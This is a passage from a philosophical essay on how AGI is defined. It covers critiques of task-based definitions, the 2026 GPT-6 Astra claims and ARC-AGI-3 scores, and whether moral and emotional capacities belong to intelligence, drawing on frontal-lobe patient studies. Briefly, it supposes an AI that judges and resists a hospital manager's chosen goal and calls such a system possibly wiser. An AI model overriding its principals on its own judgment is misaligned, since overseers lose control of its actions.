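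Ana would fail the opening definition if it required the ability to do everything that at least one human can do, although Chen and colleagues treat people like her as clear cases of general intelligence. Their looser wording about sufficient breadth and depth includes Ana, but it also includes systems whose abilities are quite unlike hers.

Daniel Story, another commenter on Daily Nous, found a related conflict. Chen and colleagues say that people would consider a bodiless alien intelligent even if it communicated only by radio, and that demanding a body shows a bias towards humans. Story replied that their own definition has this bias because it takes its list of tasks from humans. He thought the alien might be intelligent but would not have AGI as they define it, because it lacks human abilities such as motor control. Chen and colleagues could answer that motor control is only one gap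 and that their definition requires only "almost all" of the tasks. That answer works for Hawking and for a talkative alien, but not for the creatures in the clouds.

Chen and colleagues' treatment of learning is weaker. Critics say that language models need vastly more data than children do to learn the same things. They reply that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level is as good as one who took a single year. That is true of their chess, but on Chollet's definition the faster learner is more intelligent. The analogy also doesn't address a system that, like the engineer with amnesia, has stopped learning.

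### Feser's reply

The philosopher Edward Feser (2026), in *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, argues that Chen and colleagues never seriously define what they claim to have found. They explain intelligence in terms of "cognitive" tasks, and if a cognitive task is one that requires intelligence, the definition is circular. He also thinks the definition is too broad. Someone who defined gold as a yellowish metal could not use that definition to tell gold from pyrite (fool's gold), and Feser thinks theirs likewise fails to distinguish intelligence from a good imitation of it.

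He also objects that skill in mathematics, language and science is a result of intelligence, not its essence. He takes the essence to be the linked capacities to form abstract concepts, combine them into propositions and reason from one proposition to another. Brain damage can block the results while the essence remains. This account fits the case of the engineer with amnesia well, since she still forms concepts and draws conclusions.

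Feser is right that a list of clear cases won't settle a disputed one. But people can sometimes identify something without knowing its essence. Miners could tell gold from pyrite before anyone knew about atoms, because gold bends under a hammer and pyrite shatters. Chen and colleagues could likewise treat their tiers of evidence as tests that an imitation would probably fail.

Feser would not accept this, because he doesn't think the question depends on test results. He argues that computers respond to the physical form of symbols and never to their meaning, so they can only simulate intelligence, as the stage magicians Penn and Teller can only simulate magic. Better performance would only make the simulation more convincing. Tim Maudlin, a philosopher who also commented on Daily Nous, is more moderate. He accepts that we judge other people's intelligence by their behaviour, but says we are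 entitled to use what we know about how the behaviour came about. His example is fruit in a grocery shop, which we can identify at a glance unless we know that many people have been making fake fruit.

Maudlin's point is a good reason to want more evidence from a machine than from a person. But his claim that language models prove an unintelligent system can give generally good answers assumes that they are unintelligent, which is the point in dispute. Feser's argument, if it succeeds, rules out intelligence in every computer, however broad its abilities and however well it compares with people. We therefore can't use it to decide whether a particular machine is an AGI or at human level in the sense that Morris, Hendrycks and their colleagues have in mind. It bears on Searle's question of whether a machine has a mind. As one reader of Feser's blog remarked, a computer that could do any human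 job would have enormous consequences whether or not it was "really" intelligent.

### The claims about GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. At the launch, its president, Greg Brockman, ended with "Welcome to the AGI era" (quoted in Bauschard, 2026, *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*). On 6 September Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived". According to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026), Brockman had told reporters that he thought OpenAI had reached AGI but left them to decide, and OpenAI's official account did not use the term. The article also notes that Nvidia, which sold OpenAI the chips for Astra, had invested $30 billion in the company in February.

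It is unclear what either man meant. The Next Web says that Brockman used the definition in OpenAI's charter, but the wording it gives, systems generally smarter than humans, is a looser one that OpenAI has used elsewhere. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), by AGI Society, which runs a conference and a journal on the subject, finds that neither man specified a definition, a test or a threshold. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the announcement, Brockman agreed with the interviewer's suggestion that the meaning of AGI was still unsettled.

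The AGI Society therefore assessed Astra against tests that researchers had proposed, including the Turing test and Nilsson's employment test. It found no generally accepted test for AGI, and Astra had not been evaluated on some of the proposed abilities. For the Turing test, it relied on evidence from earlier GPT models.

Astra's results vary widely on the benchmarks that OpenAI did report. It solved 97.6% of the problems in FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics questions, but scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use, and 41.4% on AutomationBench. These scores don't show how Astra compares with people, even though they look like the profile of the uneven expert. A score of 41.4% would be better than human if professionals scored 30%, but much worse if they scored 90%.

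ARC-AGI-3 does allow a comparison with people. The latest in the series of puzzles that Chollet started, it consists of unfamiliar interactive environments without written instructions. The system has to explore, work out the goal and plan how to reach it. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, found that Astra needed fewer actions than its median human on 96% of the levels. It published two scores for Astra, 62.7% and 99.9%.

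The model was the same both times, but the harness was different. A harness is the software that shows the model the current state of the environment and carries out the action it chooses. Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness, which treats models from all companies alike. It scored 99.9% with an adapter that preserves OpenAI's reasoning state from one request to the next. Without the adapter, Astra presumably had to reconstruct some of its earlier thinking before each new action.

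The engineer with amnesia would get a similar pair of scores if she took a long test once without a notebook and once with one. The first score would be a better measure of her own memory, and the second of what she can achieve in ordinary life, where she has the notebook. Hendrycks and colleagues might suspect a "capability contortion", while Burnell and colleagues recommend testing a system together with its built-in tools. The 62.7% is better for comparing Astra with other companies' models under equal conditions, and the 99.9% is better for deciding whether Astra can solve this kind of puzzle. ARC Prize did not claim that either score showed Astra was an AGI, and its co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that the evidence was not there yet.

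The AGI Society also warned against crediting Astra with the work of other systems. Within days of the launch, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. A more capable internal model had produced the proof, and Astra had only helped to formalise and check it. A company's models may be able to do many things between them without any single model being able to do them all.

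### Later assessments

In October, Demis Hassabis said AGI was two to three years away, down from his earlier estimate of three to five. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026), which treats "AGI" and "human-level AI" as equivalent, reports that in April he listed continual learning, memory and mistakes in basic reasoning among the unsolved problems. He and Huang may agree about most of what Astra can do, but if Hassabis requires a system to keep learning from experience and Huang doesn't, they will date the arrival of AGI differently.

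The dispute then moved to superintelligence. According to El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026), Musk wrote on 22 November that superintelligence had arrived, after an Anthropic researcher announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a question about prime numbers unsettled since the nineteenth century. LeCun replied that no car could yet drive itself in all conditions, although most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours, and that robots could not match an untrained 8-year-old.

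These examples count against any definition of superintelligence that covers practically every field, as Bostrom's does. They count much less against AGI as Morris or Hendrycks and their colleagues define it, because both definitions leave out physical skills. But learning to drive also tests perception and judgment, so LeCun's example isn't purely physical. The announced proof is only one achievement in one field. Chilson and Schwitzgebel's warning applies to success as much as to failure, since an excellent result on one kind of task doesn't show broad ability.

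### Stipulate, grade or drop the word

When a system is an AGI on one definition but not on another, a speaker can state what they mean by the term. Huang did this in the spring, when he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that AGI had already been achieved, by which he meant an AI agent that could create a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars (R&D World, 2026). He added that the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia were zero. The definition was modest, but listeners knew what he was claiming. In September he made a similar claim without a definition, and Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* quotes the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus's complaint that there was "no evidence and no definitions".

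Stipulating a definition of AGI helps only if the definition excludes something. The investment firm Sequoia defined AGI as "the ability to figure things out". Briggs objects in *Why The Recent Claims Of AGI Fail* that a straight line fitted to data also "figures out" an answer, in a loose sense, when given a new number. Sequoia also requires background knowledge, reasoning and repeated attempts, which rules out the line, but it doesn't say how well or on how wide a range of tasks the system must succeed. Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage offered something easier to check. They named ten very different tasks and said that success at eight of them would be strong evidence that a system was general.

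Another response is to grade systems instead of giving a yes or no. Forrester, a consultancy, called AGI "just barely competent", and Bauschard called Astra "proto-AGI". *Is “general intelligence” a meaningful concept?*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a book about the dangers of superintelligence, also treats generality as a matter of degree. Grading fits the way ability develops. Chess programs went from weaker than people to stronger than the world champion, with no exact day when they became human-level.

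Grades work less well when systems have different strengths, because an overall grade depends on how we weight each ability. For this reason, Chilson and Schwitzgebel conclude that general intelligence has many dimensions and no single scale. Grading each ability separately avoids this problem and would show that the uneven expert is superb at mathematics and poor at following a ball, but it would not give the overall verdict people want when they ask whether AGI has arrived.

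The remaining option is to stop using the term "AGI". If Anyone Builds It's *Isn't ChatGPT already a general intelligence?* says that the answer could be yes or no depending on what the question means, and gives this as the reason for mostly avoiding both "AGI" and "human-level intelligence". Blili-Hamelin and colleagues make the narrower proposal that researchers stop treating AGI as the main goal of their field. Some of them had already argued, in *Unsocial Intelligence*, that definitions of AGI contain incompatible values.

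One of their reasons is that a shared word can make people seem to agree when they don't. Two laboratories can both say they are working towards AGI when one wants to automate jobs and the other wants to understand learning. The objection is to hidden disagreement, since open disputes about what words like "privacy" and "fairness" mean can be useful. Vague goals also make for bad experiments, because a researcher who hasn't said what would count as failure can present almost any result as progress.

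Blili-Hamelin and colleagues add that chance and money can lead a field to adopt goals with little scientific merit. Researchers neglected deep learning for decades, for reasons that turned out to be mistaken, while industry invested heavily in expert systems, which followed rules written by specialists. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues fear that a single goal could cause a similar mistake now. They also warn of "generality debt", in which developers rely on a tool's flexibility to put off deciding what it is for. They recommend that a wider range of people choose a variety of specific goals. Marcus has made a similar case with AlphaFold 3, which biologists use widely although it only predicts the structure of proteins and related molecules.

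Their case for specific goals is convincing, since a claim about diagnosing a disease or learning a new game is much easier to test than a claim about AGI. If the field needs a unifying goal, they suggest "supporting and benefiting human beings", which is at least as vague as AGI and open to the same disputes. Researchers also can't remove the word from agreements that already depend on it. A panel may have to decide whether OpenAI has reached AGI under its contract with Microsoft. It will need a definition, and a list of specific goals would help only if both companies accepted that list as the definition.

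## Whether moral and emotional capacities are part of intelligence

A panel deciding whether a company had reached AGI would probably test its models on mathematics, programming and office work. It is less clear whether the panel should also test their ability to comfort someone whose father has died, or whether it would matter if the models felt nothing while doing so. People who disagree about this often have different capacities in mind.

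### Five capacities under one name

Suppose a nurse is about to give a patient an injection. The patient keeps making jokes and looking at the needle. At least five things could count as the nurse's "moral and emotional capacities":

- **Knowledge:** she knows that frightened people sometimes joke, and that patients have a right to refuse treatment.
- **Recognition:** she notices that this patient is frightened and has never clearly agreed to the injection.
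- **Feeling:** she feels sympathy for him, and would feel guilty if she went ahead.
- **Motivation:** his fear and his right to refuse move her to stop, although she is behind schedule.
- **Action:** she puts the needle down, explains what it is for and asks him again.

Moral knowledge, recognising emotions, sympathy and acting well usually go together, but any of them can be missing. A student can get full marks in an ethics exam and still not notice that a friend is upset. A con artist may be excellent at recognising loneliness and use it to choose victims. Many people feel sorry for a beggar and walk past. And a nurse might stop to comfort a frightened patient only because her supervisor is watching, so she acts well without being moved by his fear or his rights.

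Moral competence, the ability to judge moral situations well, depends mainly on knowledge and recognition, and others can see it in what someone says and does. Moral motivation is harder to see. In a lecture on ethics and AI that the University of Oxford (2022) published as a podcast, the speaker argued that an agent has to act on morally relevant features, not just notice them. Moral motivation also has to be non-instrumental and independent of authority or sanction. The supervised nurse fails this condition, and so would a machine that behaved well only because its training rewarded it.

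### What the definitions include

Adams and colleagues, who drew up the 2009 roadmap to human-level AGI, came closest to including all five. Their list of 14 areas of competence includes emotion, which they divide into perceiving, expressing, controlling and understanding emotions, plus sympathy and empathy. They put altruism under motivation, and cooperation and "appropriateness" under social interaction. No area has morality in its name. Sympathy and empathy appear again, next to theory of mind, in an area about modelling oneself and others, so it is unclear whether a system would have to feel sympathy or only work out how someone feels. They offered the list as a rough guide to what researchers might test, and thought a precise list was beyond the science of the time.

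Their plans for motivating a system were also quite unlike moral motivation. In one proposed test, a system would learn a wide range of video games, and testers would convert its score in each game into a signal of pain or pleasure. The system would have a reason to act, but it would be the same reason whether the game gave points for rescuing people or for shooting them.

Hendrycks and colleagues have no domain for emotion or moral judgment. They say that their ten domains already cover interpersonal skills. The skills they cover are all forms of knowledge or recognition. Cognitive empathy, which means understanding what another person feels without necessarily sharing it, comes under common sense. Recognising emotions in faces comes under visual processing. Theory of mind comes under on-the-spot reasoning, and GPT-5 got full marks for it while GPT-4 got none. In one of their speed tests,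 the system has to pick the angriest of several voices.

Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind include social cognition as one of their ten faculties. It covers interpreting facial expressions and tone of voice, reasoning about other people's beliefs and emotions, and recognising, understanding and acting on social norms. The social skills they list are cooperation, negotiation, deception and persuasion. They note that deception and persuasion could count as harmful depending on the context, but their scheme still treats the ability to deceive as a social skill. They classify how closely a system follows human values as a "propensity", meaning something a system tends to do rather than something it can do, and they want researchers to measure propensities as well as the ten faculties. Two systems could therefore have the same cognitive profile even if one were kind and the other cruel.

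Another definition from the same company does mention morality. Slides by the research group MINT Research credit Demis Hassabis with defining AGI as AI that is at least human level in all cognitive functions, with "social/moral cognition" among the examples. "Cognition" suggests judging moral situations, which needn't include caring about them.

| Definition | Knowledge | Recognition | Feeling | Motivation | Action |
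|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legg and Hutter | If it raises reward | If it raises reward | If it raises reward | Reward only | If it raises reward |
| OpenAI's charter | If the work needs it | If the work needs it | No | No | If the work needs it |
| Adams and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Yes, as altruism | Yes |
| Morris and colleagues | If the tasks need it | Yes, as theory of mind | No | No | If the tasks need it |
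| Hendrycks and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No domain | No domain | No domain |
| Burnell and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No | Separate, as a propensity | Yes, as an ability |
| Hassabis, according to MINT Research | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |

Nearly everyone counts knowledge and recognition as part of intelligence, but hardly anyone counts feeling, partly because researchers want definitions they can test. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues point out that Morris and colleagues excluded consciousness and sentience when they defined AGI by what a system accomplishes rather than how. That choice makes testing easier, but it doesn't show that feeling is unrelated to intelligence.

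### Emotional intelligence as a mental ability

Hendrycks and colleagues take their domains from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, so if that theory is missing an emotional ability, their domains may be missing it too. In *Emotional Intelligence Is A Second-Stratum Factor Of Intelligence*, MacCann, Joseph and colleagues (2014) tested whether emotional intelligence belongs among the theory's broad abilities, which are one level below general intelligence, or *g*.

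The study used data from 688 college students on 21 measures. Fifteen covered five established abilities, with three measures for each: reasoning about new problems, acquired knowledge, quantitative reasoning, visual processing and retrieval from memory. The other six covered perceiving, understanding and managing emotions, with two measures for each. These six came from the Mayer-Salovey-Caruso Emotional Intelligence Test (MSCEIT), which has right and wrong answers.

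MacCann and colleagues then compared four kinds of statistical model, each with a different account of why some students did better than others:

- In a unidimensional model, a single ability lies behind all 21 scores.
- In a multidimensional model, there are several separate abilities, which may correlate with one another.
- In a hierarchical model, *g* influences the broad abilities, and these influence the scores.
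- In a bifactor model, *g* influences every score directly, and a narrower ability adds its own influence to some of them.

To be a broad ability in the hierarchical model, emotional intelligence has to be related to general intelligence (*g*) without being identical to it. The model expresses this relation as a loading, which would be 0 if the two were unrelated and 1 if they were identical. With a loading of 0.8, for example, *g* would account for 0.8², or 64%, of the differences between people in emotional intelligence, and the other 36% would be specific to emotion.

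MacCann and colleagues concluded that emotional intelligence fits at this level and proposed adding it to the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, with a standing similar to that of visual processing. Thomas Rhys Evans and colleagues repeated the analysis with different measures and 830 people, and their results again supported a hierarchical model.

Other psychologists doubt the tests. *Emotional Intelligence*, an article on the website Emotion Researcher, cites a series of studies suggesting that the MSCEIT and the theory behind it may be flawed. It criticises questionnaires in which people rate themselves even more strongly, since anyone can agree with a statement such as "I am sensitive to the feelings and emotions of others". *How Multidimensional Is Emotional Intelligence* reports that only the score for regulating emotions had enough reliable variation beyond general ability for researchers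 to interpret it separately. Separate scores for recognising and understanding emotions added little reliable information in that study.

If MacCann and colleagues are right, Hendrycks and colleagues have reason, under their own method, to add an eleventh domain. With equal weights, GPT-5's score of 57% would become 52% if it scored zero in the new domain and 61% if it got full marks. Hendrycks and colleagues could answer that their existing domains already test the abilities the new one would cover. The disagreement would then be about how to group the tests.

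Neither grouping would include feeling or moral motivation. The MSCEIT measures whether people can recognise the emotion in a face, or say which response would calm an angry colleague. A con artist who is good at recognising loneliness might do very well on it. These studies support treating some emotional skills as part of intelligence, but emotional skill isn't the same as moral competence, let alone goodness.

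### The argument for a moral AGI

The philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi (2025) of Stockholm University thinks that tests of skill miss what matters. In a research seminar, *Artificial General Intelligence: A Manifesto*, she argued that much AGI research makes the mistake of assuming that a machine is as intelligent as a human if it produces intelligent behaviour. She expects this research to lead to an "ersatz-AGI", a machine that mimics intelligent behaviour but lacks the capacities that make up human intelligence, most notably any capacity for moral action. Her argument has roughly these steps:

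1. An AGI is a machine at least as intelligent as a human.
2. To be as intelligent as a human, a machine needs the capacities that make up human intelligence, and not only the behaviour they produce.
3. The capacity for moral action is one of these capacities.
4. So a machine without the capacity for moral action is not an AGI.

Like Feser, Hattiangadi denies that performance is enough for intelligence. But he thinks no computer could be intelligent, while she offers a blueprint for "a true and moral AGI". In *A Philosopher's Manifesto*, a public talk in Copenhagen in December 2025, she said that machines that think like us are less frightening than machines that fool us into believing they do.

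One objection to the second step is that two things can be equal in some respect without being alike. Hendrycks and colleagues compare overall intelligence to the horsepower of an engine, and an engine can have the power of a hundred horses without any muscles. Likewise, a machine might be as intelligent as a person without having a person's capacities. Hattiangadi could reply that the comparison works for engines only because we know what power is apart from horses and can measure it in watts, whereas we have no agreed unit of intelligence. Legg and Hutter's formula was an attempt at one, but nobody can calculate it for a real system.

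This reply helps Hattiangadi less than it seems to, because even if we can't measure intelligence apart from human capacities, we still have to decide which capacities count. People have many that nobody considers necessary for intelligence. The deaf historian in the earlier example had general intelligence without hearing. Hattiangadi therefore needs a reason for the claim in the third step that morality is more central to intelligence than hearing is.

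In the University of Oxford lectures, the speaker claimed that linguistic, epistemic, causal and social-moral competences are "very entwined" in humans. They develop together from infancy, and in his view none of them would be fully realised without the others. A child who learns to ask why her brother is crying is learning about language, causes, other minds and fairness at once. If this is right, we couldn't remove the moral part of human intelligence without changing the rest.

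But the claim is about how people develop. Children also learn language while learning to walk and grasp things, yet someone who has never been able to move can still be highly intelligent. A machine may acquire the same competences in a different way, just as it can learn chess without hands. The claim in the lecture is also about competences, so even if they can't be separated, they might include moral judgment without moral motivation.

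A more direct objection to the third step is that some intelligent people seem to be amoral. Everyday dishonesty doesn't show this, because Hattiangadi requires only a *capacity* for moral action, and an accountant who embezzles money presumably has that capacity but fails to use it. The objection works only if some people lack the capacity altogether and are still as intelligent as anyone else. Psychologists and neurologists have described patients who may fit this description. If they do, the capacity for moral action is not a necessary part of an individual's intelligence, though it could still be a typical part of human intelligence.

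It would also be hard to tell an ersatz-AGI from a true one. The Oxford speaker's condition suggests a partial test, which is to remove the rewards and punishments and see what the agent does. A shopkeeper who gives the right change when he could cheat a customer undetected is probably honest, but he might be acting out of habit. Good behaviour without supervision is evidence of moral motivation, but no test of behaviour can prove it, which is a problem for a definition that a panel might have to apply.

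### Judging which goals are worth pursuing

One could also argue that morality is part of intelligence because intelligence includes choosing the right goals, but most definitions in the field assume that it doesn't. The AI researcher Stuart Russell describes a standard model on which humans or machines are intelligent to the extent that we can expect their actions to achieve their objectives, and Legg and Hutter's definition has the same structure. On this assumption, which Blili-Hamelin and colleagues call the "instrumentality thesis", being intelligent is quite different from being good at working out what matters. They trace it to David Hume, who wrote that reason is the slave of the passions, and connect it to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal.

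Bostrom's example is a machine whose only final goal is to fill the world with paperclips. Since the goal is plainly worthless, one might say that a machine which never noticed this was missing something, however cleverly it made paperclips. The argument would run:

1. Part of intelligence is the ability to judge which goals are worth pursuing.
2. Judging goals well sometimes requires moral judgment.
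3. So a machine that is incapable of moral judgment lacks part of intelligence.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues present the first premise as an alternative that AI researchers could choose, without claiming to have proved it. They say the choice depends on whether we want completely subservient machines or machines that can help us decide what to aim for. An agent able to judge goals could form its own view of an assignment and resist it.

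Suppose a hospital manager asks an AI system to reduce the average waiting time, and the system finds that the quickest way is to turn away the sickest patients, who take longest to treat. A system that realised the manager wouldn't want this would be more intelligent than one that didn't, but the instrumentality thesis can explain this as a better understanding of the goal. Now suppose the manager does want the sickest patients turned away. A system that objected would be judging the goal itself. Many people would call that system better or wiser, but fewer would call it more intelligent.

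English has separate words for being clever and being wise, which counts somewhat in favour of the instrumentality thesis. But the distinction isn't always sharp. Bostrom's own 1997 definition of superintelligence included general wisdom, and a wise person is usually someone who knows what is worth doing.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also argue that intelligence is a "thick" concept, one that both describes something and evaluates it. Health is another example, since when we call someone healthy we describe their body and also judge it to be in a good state. They conclude that nobody can define intelligence without making choices about what is valuable. This is convincing, but an evaluation needn't be a moral one. We can admire the planning of a bank robbery and still think the robbery was wrong.

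Even if we prefer machines that question their goals, it doesn't follow that questioning goals is part of intelligence. We might also prefer machines that use little electricity, but that doesn't make them more intelligent. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues could answer that what a thick concept covers depends partly on our values, so people who care about judging goals are entitled to include it in intelligence. They are entitled to do this if they say so, but other people are equally entitled to leave it out.

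Even if the argument succeeds, it establishes less than Hattiangadi wants, because its conclusion is only about moral judgment. An agent can judge that a goal is worthless and pursue it anyway, as many smokers do. The paperclip machine could explain well why the world doesn't need more paperclips and still keep making them.

### Counselling, nursing and judging as tasks

Defining AGI by breadth doesn't avoid the dispute, because a broad range of tasks includes some that call for moral competence. Nilsson's sample of jobs included home health aide and marriage and family counsellor. A counsellor who didn't see that one partner was frightened of the other would be bad at the job, however much psychology he knew. A judge has to decide whether a defendant's poverty makes a theft less serious, and a nurse has to know when a confused patient's refusal should count.

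A system could fail at all such tasks and still qualify as an AGI if they made up 10% of the list and the pass mark was 90%. However, work outside the caring professions also requires moral judgment. A programmer may have to decide whether to write software that secretly tracks employees, and a financial examiner may have to decide whether a company's mistake looks like fraud. Even learning to read involves some moral judgment. One of the tests Adams and colleagues propose would put a system through the school reading curriculum, and the teaching guide they quote expects readers to check a book for social and cultural fairness. A system with no moral competence would do somewhat worse at a large share of human work, including much that few people would think of as moral.

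Breadth requires moral competence only if the tasks involve dealing with others. Lists of human tasks include tasks of this kind, but Legg and Hutter's measure covers all computable environments, and other agents play no part in many of them. A machine exploring distant planets alone could solve a great variety of problems in geology, navigation and repair without needing to know anything about promises or fairness. Adams and colleagues rule out such cases by requiring that other agents affect how well the system does.

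Testers would also have to decide what counts as doing a moral task well. They could give a system and a panel of experienced judges the same hundred cases and check whether the system's sentencing decisions differed from the judges' more than the judges' differed from one another. This would measure agreement with those judges, who might all share the same prejudice. An English panel in the early nineteenth century would have agreed that a married woman's earnings belonged to her husband, and a machine with better moral judgment would have failed the test by disagreeing. Matching people's moral judgments can therefore differ from getting the right answer, and only the match counts under a definition of human-level AI.

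Moral competence is also useful for doing wrong. Fraud, blackmail and propaganda are cognitive tasks that some people do for a living, and they require a good understanding of what other people fear, trust and feel guilty about. A sufficiently broad system could presumably do them as well as it could do counselling. This is why Burnell and colleagues can list cooperation and deception side by side. A task-based definition includes the ability to act well, but not the inclination to use that ability when the system has the choice.

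Some tasks seem to require more than ability. A machine might write a perfect apology to a company's customers, but a sincere apology requires somebody to regret what happened. Similarly, a patient may want a nurse who really cares about him, and would feel cheated if he learned that she didn't. We could add such tasks to the list, but testers could no longer grade them by their results. Nearly all the definitions describe tasks by their results, so the wide range of human tasks they cover includes knowledge, recognition and the ability to act well, but not feeling or moral motivation.

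Feelings and motives stay outside the definition, but a system might still need them to meet it. A machine might need something like sympathy to counsel couples as well as a good human counsellor does. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues mention a possible argument that definitions should leave such questions open, because whether a system needs humanlike processes to get humanlike results is an empirical question. Every system with full moral competence might turn out to have feelings, just as every vertebrate with a heart also has kidneys. To test this, researchers should first study people who know the rules and can recognise what a situation calls for, but whose feelings or motives are unusual.

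## Evidence from people on whether the capacities come apart

Neurologists have described several people like this, and the best known is a patient called EVR. He was an accountant, a married father of two and a leader in his community before surgeons removed a large tumour from beneath his frontal lobes. The illness left him with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the lower middle part of the frontal lobes. According to *Executive function in high-functioning autism*, his intellect and memory were still above average, and he did very well on many psychological tests. But he divorced twice in two years, drifted from job to job, and went bankrupt after a risky venture with a disreputable partner. Choosing a restaurant could take him two hours or more.

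Paul Eslinger and Antonio Damasio called EVR's condition "acquired sociopathy". According to *Gender and Hemispheric Asymmetries in Acquired Sociopathy*, they chose the term because EVR, unlike people who never learn acceptable behaviour, had learned it and kept to it for most of his life. Saver and Damasio (1991) reported in *Preserved access and processing of social knowledge in a patient* that he could still retrieve this knowledge and reason with it. Damasio's group at the University of Iowa has used several tests of such knowledge and reasoning, which ask, for example, whether a man should steal a drug to save his wife's life, what might happen after someone receives too much money by mistake, and how a newcomer could meet people in the neighbourhood.

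EVR seems to have kept his moral knowledge while his conduct got much worse. But a test question gives the relevant facts and allows plenty of time, much like McCarthy's "bounded informatic situation". In ordinary life, EVR had to find the relevant facts himself and decide when to stop thinking. He may have lost some of that ability, which would be a cognitive failure that intelligence tests don't detect. His trouble choosing restaurants suggests this, because that choice isn't a moral problem.

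### Somatic markers and the Iowa Gambling Task

Damasio thought that patients like EVR had lost a kind of feeling that helps people choose. *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis* (Maia and McClelland, 2004) describes a somatic marker as a bodily state, or the brain's representation of one, that corresponds to an emotional reaction to a possible action and reflects how good or bad the action's outcome would be. Someone who once lost money to a dishonest partner might feel uneasy about a similar offer and refuse it before working out what was wrong. Damasio's hypothesis is that such markers often help with normal decisions, sometimes without the person noticing them, so a patient without markers would have to reason through every option.

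In 1994 Antoine Bechara, Damasio and two colleagues published a card game that imitates real decisions, the Iowa Gambling Task. It works like this:

1. The player sees four decks of cards and hears only that the aim is to finish with as much play money as possible.
2. The player takes one card at a time from any deck. Every card wins money, and some cards also bring a loss.
3. Two decks pay $100 a card but have heavy losses. The other two pay $50 and have light losses.
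4. The game ends after 100 cards, which the player doesn't know in advance.

| Over ten cards | A $100 deck | A $50 deck |
|---|---|---|
| Winnings | $1,000 | $500 |
| Losses | $1,250 | $250 |
| Result | $250 down | $250 up |

The $100 decks look better at first. In one of them, each of the first nine cards wins $100 with no loss, and the tenth wins $100 but loses $1,250.

Healthy players gradually move to the $50 decks. In a 1997 experiment, Bechara's group also recorded skin conductance, which rises when a person sweats slightly. Healthy players had a stronger response just before taking a card from a bad deck, apparently before they could explain which decks were bad. Patients with ventromedial damage did not develop this response and kept choosing the $100 decks, even though some could correctly say which decks were good and bad.

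Maia and McClelland suspected that the healthy players had known more than they had reported. Bechara's group had asked them only to tell all they knew about the game and how they felt about it. Maia and McClelland put these open questions to 20 students and gave another 20 a detailed questionnaire. It asked players to rate each deck, to name the only one they would keep, and to estimate how much each deck paid, how often it brought a loss, and how large the average loss was. For example, a player might say that a deck paid $100 a card and that half its cards brought a loss, with an average loss of $250. By those estimates, the deck would lose the player an average of $25 a card (100 − 0.5 × 250 = −25), so this player would know enough to avoid it.

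Each time Maia and McClelland asked, most players could identify one of the two decks that had given them the best results so far. Players identified those decks more reliably than they chose them, and nearly everyone who chose well also had estimates that would justify the choice. So the choices could be explained without unconscious feelings. Maia and McClelland did not claim to have ruled such feelings out, since people may be able to report a fact without having used it to choose.

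Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (2005), in *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis*, pointed out that this experiment had not tested patients or measured skin conductance. Other researchers later recorded both players' bodily responses and what they knew. They found that most players knew enough to choose well after about 40 cards, and that before then their warning responses did not differ between good and bad decks. This supports Maia and McClelland on the timing, but it doesn't explain why the patients did badly.

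Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah offered a different explanation for the patients' results. Because the $100 decks start well, a successful player has to abandon an early preference. Fellows and Farah rearranged the cards to remove this early advantage, and patients with ventromedial damage then did about as well as healthy people. In an earlier experiment by Edmund Rolls and colleagues, patients with frontal damage learned to touch one pattern on a screen and not another. When the rewards switched, they could report the change but didn't adjust their behaviour.

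Supporters and critics of the somatic marker hypothesis both accept that a person can know which deck is bad and keep choosing it, so this gap between knowledge and action doesn't depend on the hypothesis. They disagree about whether the patient lacks a warning feeling or has trouble giving up a habit. The task involves only the player's own winnings, so it doesn't test concern for other people.

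### Moral judgments after frontal damage

*Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements* (Koenigs, Young and colleagues, 2007) tested feelings for others more directly. The study included six patients who had suffered damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex as adults, 12 patients with damage elsewhere in the brain, and 12 healthy people. A psychologist used interviews and reports from families to rate the six patients' capacity for empathy, embarrassment and guilt. Five were severely impaired in all three, and the sixth was mildly to moderately impaired. All six also had abnormally weak skin responses to disturbing pictures.

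Their IQs were 84, 91, 104, 106, 109 and 143, where the average is 100. The patient who scored 143 did better than about 99.8% of people and was among the five with severe impairments. This is good evidence that high measured intelligence doesn't require near-normal guilt and empathy. But two of the six had poor general memory, and another did badly on tests of flexible thinking and self-control.

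The participants read 50 scenarios, including 21 "personal" dilemmas about directly harming someone. Eight of these were easy, such as whether to abandon a baby to avoid the burden of caring for it, and every patient rejected the proposed action, as did nearly everyone else. In the other 13, a distressing act would bring a larger benefit, such as a parent smothering a baby to save a group of people. The patients were more likely than the healthy group to approve of the harm in these 13 dilemmas (odds ratio 4.7). If healthy people approved 40% of the time, that ratio would mean the patients approved about 76% of the time.

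Koenigs and colleagues suggest that the patients relied on explicit rules, such as that one shouldn't harm people and that saving more lives is better. In the easy cases these rules give the usual answer. When the rules conflict, most people also feel horror at the act itself, but the patients did not feel enough of it to reject the act. Their answers were unusual but not necessarily wrong, since some moral philosophers would also save the larger number. So the experiment shows that feeling influences some moral judgments, but not that it improves them.

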